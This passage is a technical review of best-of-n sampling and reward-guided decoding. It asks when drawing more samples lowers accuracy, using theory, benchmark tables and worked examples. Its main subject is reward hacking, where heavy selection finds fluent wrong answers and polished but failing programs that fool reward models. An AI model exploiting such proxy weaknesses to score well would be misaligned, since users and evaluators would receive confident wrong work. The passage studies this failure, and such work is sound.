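So far Q has been given. To explain why it might turn down, Gui and colleagues model the score as the true reward plus an error that is independent of it. On a verifiable task the true reward is 1 or 0. For a response to score s, a correct one needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong one needs an error of s. If p is the probability density of the error, Bayes' rule gives:

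odds that a response scoring s is correct = (odds for the base model) × p(s − 1) / p(s)

A very high score is good evidence of correctness only if an error of s is much rarer than an error of s − 1. Whether it is depends on how fast the tail of the error distribution thins out. The table applies the formula to a base model that is right half the time, and its last row lets the size of the error depend on correctness:

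| Error distribution | Chance correct at a score of 2 | At a score of 5 | At a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom (heavy-tailed) | 74% | 65% | 54% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones | 69% | 12% | nearly 0% |

When the reward's error is Gaussian, each extra point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before. An extremely high score therefore almost certainly belongs to a correct answer, and accuracy keeps improving as n grows. The improvement is slow because the share of wrong answers shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n.

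In the tails of a Laplace distribution, an error of s is always rarer than an error of s − 1 by the same factor. Beyond a certain point, a higher score therefore adds no information, and accuracy levels off above the base model's average.

With heavy-tailed errors, each further increase in the size of an error reduces its probability by a smaller proportion. An error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, so a score of 20 is almost no evidence that an answer is correct, and accuracy returns to the base average as n grows. If best-of-n beats random choice at some n, accuracy must therefore peak at a finite n. Extreme scores also appear at small n. Under the Student-t errors in the table, about one response in 42 scores above 5, compared with one in 63,000 under the Gaussian errors.

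Gui and colleagues find that more draws never lower Q if the errors are independent of quality and log-concave, which means that the rate at which the tail thins out never slows down. For any other independent error distribution, there is some two-valued true reward for which Q falls at some point as draws increase. A stronger correlation between the score and the true reward doesn't make the errors log-concave. Under heavy tails, it makes the downturn later and smaller but doesn't prevent it.

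They tested these predictions in simulations with up to 512 draws. With Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, accuracy eventually fell at all six levels of correlation they tried. It never turned down with Laplace errors, and it improved steadily with Gaussian errors. Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom are still technically heavy-tailed, but accuracy rose throughout. The theory predicts a downturn in that case only far beyond 512 draws, where it would probably never matter in practice.

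The last row of the table drops the assumption of independence. The errors are Gaussian, which ought to be safe, but they vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Correct answers score one point higher on average, but far out in the tail the wider spread of the wrong answers outweighs that advantage, and nearly every extreme score belongs to a wrong answer. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that with Gaussian errors, accuracy tends towards the level of true reward at which the errors are largest. If that is the lowest level, best-of-n does worse than picking a response at random. In one simulated case that failed in this way, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

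Yano and colleagues reach the same result by comparing the score distributions of correct and wrong answers directly. Moving from one draw to two raises accuracy if the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time. At large n, what counts is which group has the heavier upper tail. When both groups have Gaussian scores, reward hacking occurs if correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) and wrong answers the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The highest wrong score then catches up with the highest correct score at around

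n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

For the last row of the table, this gives n* = e², or about 7 draws. This is only a rough estimate of the peak, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the standard deviation of the wrong answers. If that were 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be e⁸, or about 3,000 draws.

This may well be the most realistic of the four cases. When a reward model rewards fluent presentation, its errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, because polished wrong answers will score much higher than obviously broken ones. Yano and colleagues scored large pools of mathematics answers with several recent reward models and found that correct answers had higher mean scores, while wrong answers often had higher variance. But only the upper tail affects which response is selected, and a long lower tail of broken answers raises the variance without giving any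 wrong answer the top score.

### Average error and coverage

Huang and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the errors. They ask what an evaluator could guarantee knowing only two numbers, both defined for a given prompt:

- The reward error ε² is the mean squared difference between proxy reward and true reward over the base model's responses.
- Coverage compares the base model with a better policy that one would like to match. It is the average, over that policy's responses, of how many times more likely each response is under it than under the base model. A large value means that good responses are rare in the base model's output.

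On a verifiable task, the natural policy to match returns only the base model's correct answers. If the base model is right a quarter of the time, each correct answer is four times as likely under that policy as under the base model, so coverage is 4. In general, coverage is 1/p, where p is the base model's accuracy on the prompt.

When no response is more than C times as likely under the better policy, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall of best-of-n, up to constant factors and for rewards between 0 and 1, by

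e^(−n/C) + √(n·ε²)

The term e^(−n/C) is the risk that none of the n draws is good enough, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The term √(n·ε²) is the possible loss from trusting the reward model. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make an inaccurately scored response up to n times as common among the winners as it was among the draws. The mean squared error among the winners is therefore at most n·ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that.

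To see the bound at work, take a base model that is right a quarter of the time and a reward model that scores correct answers near 1 and wrong ones near 0, with one exception. A particular kind of wrong answer, which makes up 1% of all responses, scores slightly higher than any correct one. The reward error is then about 0.01. The table leaves out the constant factors in the bound:

| n | Risk of no good draw | Cost of trusting the reward | Bound on the shortfall | Actual share of wrong answers |
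|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The bound is loose but has the right shape, and both right-hand columns are at or near their lowest at n = 12. By then, the base model has almost certainly produced a correct answer, so further draws mainly add chances to hit the bad 1%.

A different reward model with the same ε² might do no harm. Suppose it scores every response exactly 0.1 too high. The reward error is again 0.01, but the ranking is perfect, so best-of-64 is wrong only if all 64 draws are wrong, which almost never happens. Whether accuracy falls depends on how the errors are distributed across responses, which the average error doesn't measure.

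Huang and colleagues prove that for any level of reward error ε and any sufficiently large n, there is some combination of base model, reward model and true reward for which best-of-n falls short by about √(n·ε²), even with good coverage. An evaluator who knows only the average error therefore can't rule out that performance declines beyond some critical n. The proof doesn't show that performance declines with a typical reward model. It is also consistent with the steady improvement that Gui and colleagues derive for Gaussian errors, because their derivation assumes much more about the errors.

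Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can be inefficient even at the ideal n. If coverage is good on average but some responses are far more likely under the better policy than under the base model, best-of-n's shortfall can't in general shrink faster than ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε. Ignoring constants and the effect of coverage, ε = 0.01 gives 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.010 for the best possible method. They conclude that the number of draws shouldn't also have to control over-optimisation, and they design an algorithm that separates the two.

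### Does the pessimistic result depend on the yardstick?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, disputes the inefficiency but not the decline. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. The reply starts from that paper's own experiments, in which well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more elaborate algorithm.

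They change two definitions. They replace expected true reward with a win rate, the probability that a selected response has a higher true reward than a fresh response from the base model, counting ties as half. (This win rate is based on the true reward, not an LLM judge.) They replace squared error with pairwise error, which measures how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two base-model responses is better. Their argument for pairwise error is that developers train reward models on comparisons, and that doubling every score changes the squared error without changing what best-of-n selects.

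With these definitions, best-of-n at a well-chosen n is as good as any method that works by sampling and scoring, up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier lower bound relied on rare responses with very high true reward. Missing them lowers expected reward a lot but win rate only a little, because win rate counts an enormously better response the same as a slightly better one. The two results are therefore consistent, and the choice between them depends on whether the size of an improvement matters to the user. That size is hard to define for creative writing, which favours Sriraman and Block's use of win rate. If a few responses are worth far more than the rest, expected reward seems the better measure.

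Reward hacking is still possible after the change. Sriraman and Block prove a bound that still contains a term proportional to n times the pairwise error, and they state that too large an n can make the selected responses worse. They propose a variant of best-of-n to prevent this.

Much of the dispute disappears for tasks with an answer key, where a response can only be right or wrong. The win rate then equals 0.5 plus half the difference in accuracy between the method and the base model, so win rate and accuracy always agree on which method is better. Huang and colleagues' more favourable bound also applies, because coverage is 1/p for every correct answer, and under that bound well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal.

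However, the new error measure fits these tasks poorly. Two correct answers to the same question tie under the true reward, as do two wrong ones, and such ties make up at least half of all pairs. A reward model that gives every response a different score breaks all of these ties, and Sriraman and Block's definition counts each broken tie as half an error. Such a model therefore has a pairwise error of at least 0.25, even if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. At n = 4, the product of n and the error is then at least 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no guarantee even for a reward model that selects perfectly. The calibration curve avoids this problem because it averages correctness at each rank and doesn't penalise how a reward model orders two correct answers.

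## What happens to accuracy as best-of-n draws more samples?

Drawing more samples can lower accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, one of the first benchmarks where this could be checked, and trained a reward model, called a verifier, to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. Best-of-n accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They explained that a long enough search finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. Annotators' stylistic preferences can't explain the decline, because the verifier was trained on correctness labels.

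Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They labeled data with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and used the smaller models to select responses. As n grew, the gold score of the selected responses could rise and then fall. Because the gold score comes from a reward model, a drop in it doesn't show that fewer answers are correct, although later papers often cite this result as the standard demonstration of reward hacking.

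Experiments with an answer key have since produced curves of every kind. Some of them fall steeply, some rise throughout and many go flat.

### Four reward models at n = 8,192

Huang and colleagues covered the widest range of n, simulating best-of-n up to n = 8,192 by repeatedly drawing subsamples from about 20,000 responses to each prompt. With OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the decline in GSM8K accuracy appeared with several small base models, even as the proxy reward kept climbing.

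They also compared four reward models at n = 8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The table shows the percentage lift over the base model's accuracy. "Lift" usually means a relative increase, so +10% would be a rise from, say, 60% to 66%.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | +3.3 ± 4.0 |
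| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +7.6 ± 6.1 | +15.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +25.4 ± 6.1 | +41.7 ± 4.4 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +16.2 ± 6.4 | +21.7 ± 4.2 |

Only one of the twelve results is a clear loss. OASST's loss on MMLU is about as large as its margin of error, and the other three reward models improved accuracy on every task. Best-of-8,192 returns a response that is, on average, above the 99.98th percentile of the reward model's ranking, yet the responses that Llama-RM and Armo-RM ranked highest were still correct more often than ordinary ones. These results are some of the strongest evidence that a large n can be safe, although the paper is best known for its theory of reward hacking.

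However, a measurement at a single n can't show whether accuracy was higher at a smaller n. Gemma-RM's 4.1% gain on GSM8K may have been larger with fewer samples. The gain also depends on how many answers the base model gets wrong. Phi-3-Mini gets more wrong on MATH than on GSM8K, so the same quality of ranking can produce a larger gain on MATH.

On GSM8K, the lift increases with the size of the reward model, which suggests that larger models resist reward hacking better. But on the other two tasks, Llama-RM did better than Armo-RM even though it has less than half as many parameters. The comparison also doesn't isolate size, because the four models come from different developers and were trained on different data.

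### Steep falls by n = 512

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found much larger losses at a smaller n. Their base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and they doubled n step by step from 1 to 512. The reward model was again called OASST, but it was a version built on the DeBERTa architecture and not the 1.4-billion-parameter model above. They tested it on GSM8K, on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them not mathematical. The losses below come from unrounded figures:

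| Task | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Loss in points | Share of the peak lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% ± 1.2 | 71.5% ± 0.3 | 7.7 | 10% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% ± 0.3 | 8.5% ± 1.0 | 3.0 | 26% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% ± 1.0 | 1.7% ± 0.1 | 15.6 | 90% |

The highest of ten measured values tends to overstate the true peak, for the same reason that the highest of n scores overstates quality. Given the margins, this bias could add at most about a point to the measured loss on GSM8K, far less than the loss itself. On MATH-500 the loss is 15 problems out of 500. The margins come from three resamplings of the responses, so they probably don't cover the uncertainty from which 500 problems are in the benchmark.

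On BIG-Bench Hard, fewer than 2% of the selected answers were correct at n = 512. Random guessing would do better than that on the benchmark's many multiple-choice tasks, so part of the drop may come from answers in a format the scoring rule couldn't parse.

Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer reward models, the 0.6-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family released in 2025. Both did worse than the older OASST model.

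Yu and colleagues also looked at the responses that the reward model scored highly. In one GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. The response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 worked through numbered steps, but it took half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and arrived at 50. In another problem, a high-scoring response treated a monthly interest rate as an annual one and also made an arithmetic error. Both responses explain every step at length, and a reader who doesn't redo the calculations could easily miss the mistakes.

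By contrast, a short, correct answer to a problem about hamsters and guinea pigs ranked 976th out of 1,000. Its raw score was 0.31, higher than the winning laundry response's 0.15, which shows why scores on different questions aren't comparable. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

Yu and colleagues also needed a setting where reward hacking occurs, because they were testing a remedy for it. They describe OASST as a strong baseline for demonstrating reward hacking. Their results show that plain best-of-n can lose a lot of accuracy by n = 512, but estimating how often this happens requires a broader sample of reward models.

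### Thirteen reward models on the PPE pools

Gui and colleagues provide such a sample by applying 13 trained reward models to each of the five PPE tasks, which gives 65 pairings. The responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini, with 32 responses per prompt and about 512 prompts per task.

With a marked pool of 32 responses, there is no need to simulate best-of-n by repeated sampling. Rank the responses to a prompt from the lowest score (j = 1) to the highest (j = 32), and let c_j be 1 if the response at rank j is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected accuracy of best-of-n on that prompt is then

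V(n) = Σ_j c_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(32, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The response at rank j wins exactly when it is among the n drawn and the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 responses below it. The fraction is the probability of that event. Averaging V(n) over prompts gives the whole curve from n = 1 to n = 32 without any randomness from the choice of subsets.

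To find reward models whose highest scores are unreliable, Gui and colleagues computed the "tail excess", which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses minus the accuracy of all 32. At n = 8, about 70% of the selected responses come from these four. A negative tail excess means that the four are less accurate on average than a random draw from the 32.

The tail excess was negative in 6 of the 65 pairings, all of them on the programming task MBPP+. None of the 13 reward models had a negative tail on competition mathematics, on either set of multiple-choice questions or on instructions that a program can check. "Six out of 65" makes the problem sound rarer than it is for a developer who works on code, though, because on MBPP+ it affected nearly half of the reward models:

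| Reward model on MBPP+ | Correct program ranked above wrong one | Best n | Accuracy lost from the best n to n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

The best n for each reward model in this table agrees with a prediction by Yano and colleagues that a second sample raises accuracy only if the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time. With the two reward models above 50%, accuracy rose a little at the second sample and then fell. With the four below 50%, accuracy fell from the second sample on, so it was highest without the reward model. A test at n = 2 would have caught these four, but Eurus-RM-7B would have passed it despite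 lowering accuracy at larger n.

Gui and colleagues tested on separate prompts whether a smaller n would have done better, and corrected for the number of tests. Of the six losses, those of Eurus-RM-7B, Starling-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-4-340B were statistically significant, while the other two could be chance. Of the 65 pairings, only the one with Eurus-RM-7B had a statistically supported rise and fall in accuracy, with an interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points for the loss.

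Whether negative tails appear only on code depends slightly on how the tail is defined. If the tail is the top two responses instead of the top four, one pairing on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, also becomes negative. If it is the top eight, Eurus-RM-7B becomes marginally positive. The method can detect failures outside code. NaiveVerbosityModel, a deliberately crude scorer in PPE that serves as a control, had a negative tail on all five tasks.

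### What goes wrong on code

Gui and colleagues compared the wrong programs at the top of the six rankings with the other wrong programs, and found that the top-ranked ones were polished programs that failed a test rather than broken ones. They were about 13% longer, with three more lines, and were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the required function and to document it. The largest differences were in presentation. Explanatory text outside the code was 13 percentage points more common in the top-ranked programs, and worked examples or assertions were 13 points less common.

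These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the explanatory text caused the high scores. Polish can't fully explain the failure either, because reward models in RM-Bench favoured elaborate wrong answers about as strongly on mathematics as on code, yet the PPE mathematics pools show no such failure. Code may differ because a program can be almost right. MBPP+ adds many test cases to an earlier benchmark, and a program that handles ordinary inputs but fails on an empty list counts as wrong. A reward model would have to work through the unusual cases to notice the error, whereas a wrong final number in a mathematics problem often follows from a visible slip.

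The failures also depend on which model wrote the programs. On programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top four choices of Eurus-RM-7B were 13.0 points more accurate than the average, and accuracy fell only 1.1 points from the best n to n = 32. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate than the average, and accuracy fell 17.8 points. The 5.9-point loss in the table is an average over very different cases. The other five reward models with a negative tail also had a positive tail for at least one base model.

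Given this reversal, the 59 pairings that looked healthy could also include bad results with individual base models, because each is an average over four of them. A developer who plans to use best-of-n with a particular base model should therefore measure accuracy on that model's responses rather than rely on a pooled result.

### Longer curves on mathematics

A pool of 32 responses can't show what happens at n = 256, so Gui and colleagues ran a second study with 256 responses per problem. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the problems were the 500 of MATH-500 and the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set. The table shows the n with the highest accuracy and the loss from there to n = 256, in percentage points, with a 95% interval:

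| Reward model | Best n, MATH-500 | Loss by n = 256 | Best n, GSM8K | Loss by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.2-1B | 24 | 0.5 (−1.8 to 2.8) | 12 | 0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 160 | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.2) | 12 | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4) |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-4B | 256 | none | 24 | 0.3 (−0.4 to 1.0) |
| Tulu-3 8B | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | 16 | 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.3) |

None of the eight curves has a statistically supported fall in accuracy. On GSM8K, the intervals are narrow enough that a loss larger than 1.7 points is implausible for any of the four reward models, so a decline like the 7.7 points above would have been obvious. The curves don't rise much either. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest somewhere between 12 and 24 samples, and the remaining 230 or more samples produced no measurable gain.

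One variation did produce a clear fall. When the researchers gave Tulu-3 8B only the answer, without the question, its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 6.0 points by n = 256, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.8. The obvious explanation is that a reward model can't judge an answer to a question it hasn't seen. Two controls speak against it:

- They replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]" but kept the normal layout of a user's question followed by an assistant's answer. Accuracy now peaked at n = 96, and the later loss of 0.8 points was within chance.
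- They paired each answer with the wrong question, again in the normal layout. The reward model ranked only 61% of pairs correctly, close to the 58% it managed with the answer alone, yet the loss was 1.0 point and also within chance.

The failing condition differed from the others in its layout. With the question removed entirely, the answer took the place of the user's message, an arrangement the reward model had not been trained on. Gui and colleagues therefore treat the layout as an important confounder and don't attribute the fall in accuracy to the missing question alone. Anyone who finds that accuracy falls with n should check how the code passes responses to the reward model before concluding that the reward model is bad.

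### One reward model, two results

The smallest Skywork model in this table is also one of the two with which Yu and colleagues found a rise and fall on GSM8K. The reward model and the benchmark are the same in both studies, so neither the age or size of the reward model nor the type of task can explain why their results differ. The remaining differences are in how the researchers produced and marked the responses:

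| | Yu and colleagues | Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 |
| Length limit on GSM8K | 500 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Required form of the answer | A number after four hash signs | A boxed answer |
| Largest n | 512 | 256 |

The range of n probably matters least here. No response is more than twice as likely to be selected under best-of-512 as under best-of-256, because the ratio of the two densities is 2u²⁵⁶, where u is the response's reward quantile, and this never exceeds 2. A fault at the top of the ranking must therefore lower accuracy at n = 256 by at least half as much as it does at n = 512. A 7-point drop at n = 512 would imply a drop of at least 3.5 points at n = 256, which is more than the GSM8K intervals allow.

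The sampling settings are a more promising explanation. A lower temperature makes the base model favour its most likely tokens more strongly, and top-p 0.95 discards the least likely tokens at each step, so both make unusual responses rarer. Yu and colleagues attribute reward hacking to such responses, because drawing many samples turns up text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores such text unreliably. If they are right, these settings should delay or prevent the fall in accuracy. Neither study varied the temperature, so this remains a guess.

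The base models also differ in strength. A stronger model produces fewer wrong answers, so the reward model has fewer chances to prefer one. Yu and colleagues avoided some other open models because benchmark problems may have leaked into their training data. If that happened with Qwen2.5, the model would have produced correct answers from memory, and its curves would look better than they would on new problems.

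### How much a curve up to n = 32 can rule out

The PPE results and the falls at n = 512 can both be right, since best-of-32 and best-of-512 mostly return responses from different parts of the ranking. The table shows what share of the winners comes from the very top at the largest n in each experiment:

| Experiment | Largest n | Winners from the top 1% | Winners from the top 0.1% | Winners from the top 0.01% |
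|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues, PPE | 32 | 27% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | 256 | 92% | 23% | 2.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 512 | 99% | 40% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 8,192 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 56% |

The ratio argument from the previous section of the comparison is much weaker between n = 32 and n = 512. Best-of-512 can make a response 16 times as likely to win as best-of-32 does, so a fault in ranking the top responses that lowers accuracy by 8 points at n = 512 may lower it by as little as half a point at n = 32. Half a point is too small to detect with about 500 prompts per task, and the general improvement from better ranking of the other responses would hide it anyway. The 59 healthy pairings are therefore good evidence about n up to 32 but almost no evidence about n = 512.

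Measuring accuracy at larger n doesn't fully remove the problem. Gui and colleagues prove that for any accuracy curve measured up to some n, another calibration curve can match it arbitrarily closely over that range and still return to the base model's accuracy at larger n. The proof doesn't show that such a collapse is likely. Llama-RM and Armo-RM still gave large gains at n = 8,192, so a later collapse would have to come from a fault in roughly the top 0.01% of their rankings.

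How much this uncertainty matters depends on the use. Best-of-512 generates 512 answers to deliver one, which is too expensive for most services to do for ordinary questions. The PPE range is closer to practice for those services. Large values of n are more plausible when one good answer justifies a lot of computation, or when developers use best-of-n to create training data.

### Task, size and age

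PPE provides the clearest evidence that the task matters. It used the same 13 reward models, four base models and range of n for all five tasks, and only code produced negative tails. The comparison can't be extended past n = 32, because none of the longer curves covers code generation. That leaves no measurement here of code with hundreds of samples, the combination that looks most likely to go wrong.

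Accuracy can fall on mathematics too. There were no negative tails on mathematics in PPE and no supported falls with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the reward model saw the normal input, but accuracy fell with both OASST models and the two smallest Skywork models. Part of the difference may come from how answers were marked, since Yu and colleagues note that not every response with the right answer followed the required format.

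In the PPE results on code, larger reward models seem to do better when other things are equal, but reward models seldom differ only in size. Starling-RM-7B and the two smaller InternLM2 models had a negative tail, while the largest model in each family, with 34 billion and 20 billion parameters respectively, did not. But Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest of the 13 models, also had a negative tail, and Athene-RM-8B, with a fortieth of its parameters, did not.

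A reward model's age is an even weaker guide. Among the reward models tested since 2025, the OASST models are the oldest and have the worst record on mathematics, but the small Skywork models from 2025 showed the same pattern with the same base model. In these recent studies, every trained reward model that failed on mathematics with normal input had fewer than about 1.5 billion parameters. Larger ones aren't necessarily safe, though. Huang and colleagues' comparison at a single n could have missed a decline from an earlier peak, and Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall in 2021 with a verifier of 6 billion parameters.

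All of these base models date from 2024, and none is among the strongest models of 2026. Current models answer nearly all GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, so best-of-n can improve accuracy there only slightly. Accuracy could still fall if the reward model ranks a handful of wrong answers above thousands of correct ones. But the published curves mostly omit the harder tasks on which developers would now use best-of-n.

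## What happens to accuracy when a reward steers the text as it is written?

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the response is being written, so it can abandon a wrong approach early, but the reward model has to score unfinished text. There is much less evidence about accuracy for this method than for best-of-n. Researchers who steer with preference rewards have mostly measured reward and preference, and most of the accuracy figures come from rewards built for mathematics.

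### Guidance one token at a time

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add a reward term to the score that the base model gives each candidate token v:

score(v) = (base model's score for v) + w × r(text so far with v attached)

The weight w sets the strength of the guidance, and w = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Each new token takes four steps:

1. List the k tokens that are most likely under the base model. The main experiments use k = 10.
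2. Attach each one to the text so far and compute the reward of the result.
3. Multiply each reward by w and add it to the base model's score for that token.
4. Append the token with the highest total, or draw one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is a temperature.

If the base model's score is a log-probability and τ = 1, the random version multiplies each token's base probability by e^(wr) and rescales. This has the same form as the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with w in place of λ, but here r scores a fragment, while the exact solution uses the reward of a whole response.

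### Guidance one segment at a time

Scoring every candidate token in a 128-token response, with 40 candidates at each position, takes 5,120 reward evaluations. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about 40 evaluations with CARDS, which scores short segments.

A language model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less certain about how the next one starts. CARDS therefore ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the base model's uncertainty, reaches a set threshold. The reward model scores the text so far with the new segment attached, and CARDS keeps the segment with probability

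min(1, e^((r − t)/β))

where t is a target score and β, set to 0.7, controls the tolerance for low scores. A segment that meets the target always stays. One that falls a point short stays 24% of the time, and one that falls two points short stays 6% of the time. After a rejection, the base model writes a new segment. The target rises as the response gets longer, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

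With LLaMA-7B, CARDS generated 100 responses in 76 minutes, compared with 239 minutes for token-level guidance. CARDS needed more computation from the base model because it discarded some of the generated text, but the reduction in reward evaluations was much larger.

### What the score of a fragment should measure

Li and colleagues also derive what an exact segment-level method would do. In this report's notation, it would choose the next segment with probability proportional to

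(base probability of the segment) × (average of e^(λr) over all the ways the base model might finish the response)

Here r is the reward of the finished response. Computing the average would require generating many endings for every candidate, so both methods use the fragment's score instead. This works only if a fragment's score predicts how good the finished response will be.

Reward-model training gives little reason to expect reliable scores for partial text. Most reward models learn from pairs of complete responses, so they get no examples of how to score an unfinished argument. Token-level guidance is the more vulnerable of the two methods because the fragments it scores can stop in the middle of a sentence or even a word.

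Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model remains accurate when fragments end at natural boundaries. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, they found that scores for CARDS's segments correlated more strongly with the full response's score than scores for fixed-length segments did. But this test didn't involve calculations, and it compared segment scores with the final reward rather than with correctness. In a mathematical solution, a complete, well-written sentence can still send the rest of the solution in the wrong direction.

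On a verifiable task, the quality of a fragment can be defined exactly as q, the probability that the base model reaches the right answer if it continues from that fragment. If r is the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average in the exact rule becomes 1 + q(e^λ − 1), which depends on the fragment only through q. An evaluator can estimate q as the fraction of, say, 50 sampled continuations that are correct, and can then check whether the reward model's scores for fragments rise with q.

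### A fluent step in the wrong direction

Suppose pens cost 3 dollars each, orders over 30 dollars get 5 dollars off, and a customer buys 12 pens. The correct total is 36 − 5 = 31 dollars. The response so far reads "12 pens at 3 dollars each come to 36 dollars", which is right, and the base model has three ways to continue. (The numbers are invented.)

| Next step | Base probability | Reward of the text so far | Chance of a correct final answer |
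|---|---|---|---|
| "The order is over 30 dollars, so the discount applies." | 60% | 1.2 | 95% |
| "So the 12 pens cost 36 dollars in total." | 30% | 2.0 | 5% |
| "Adding the 5 dollars gives 41 dollars." | 10% | 0.4 | 0% |

The second step is wrong, but it reads like a finished answer to the question. The first step is right, but as a complete response it would be a poor one, because it stops before giving a total. A reward model trained on complete responses could easily prefer the second. If guidance applies to this one step and the base model then finishes alone, the random version of the ARGS rule gives:

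| Weight w | Chance of choosing the correct step | Average reward of the text so far | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.36 | 59% |
| 1 | 46% | 1.58 | 46% |
| 2 | 28% | 1.76 | 31% |

The exact rule, using the true reward and λ = 1, would choose the correct step 79% of the time. The version of ARGS that always takes the highest total picks the correct step for any w below 0.87 and the wrong one for any w above that, so its accuracy drops more abruptly, from 95% to 5%.

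The same reward model might do very well with best-of-n. If every finished response that reaches 31 dollars scores higher than every one that doesn't, best-of-4 gets this question right 97% of the time. So a good on-task result for best-of-n doesn't show that the reward model is safe to use for steering.

### Many small selections

A response contains many steps, and the effects of choosing each one accumulate. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The base model then solves the problem 11% of the time. The table compares two ways of spending the same amount of generation, four whole solutions or four candidates for each step:

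| Scorer | Best of four whole solutions | Best of four at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers correct work | 37% | 98% |
| Chooses at random | 11% | 11% |
| Always prefers wrong work | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |

The first row shows why steering is appealing in mathematics. If all four complete solutions contain an error, choosing among them can't help, but choosing step by step can combine the good parts of different attempts. The limit on best-of-n accuracy, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, doesn't apply to steering.

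Step-by-step selection also moves the output further from the base model. The KL divergences of the steps add up, so ten rounds of best-of-4 give up to 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 1,600 samples to reach that value, according to the formula for its KL divergence. The formula gives only an upper bound, but it shows that choosing among a few samples at every step can amount to strong optimisation.

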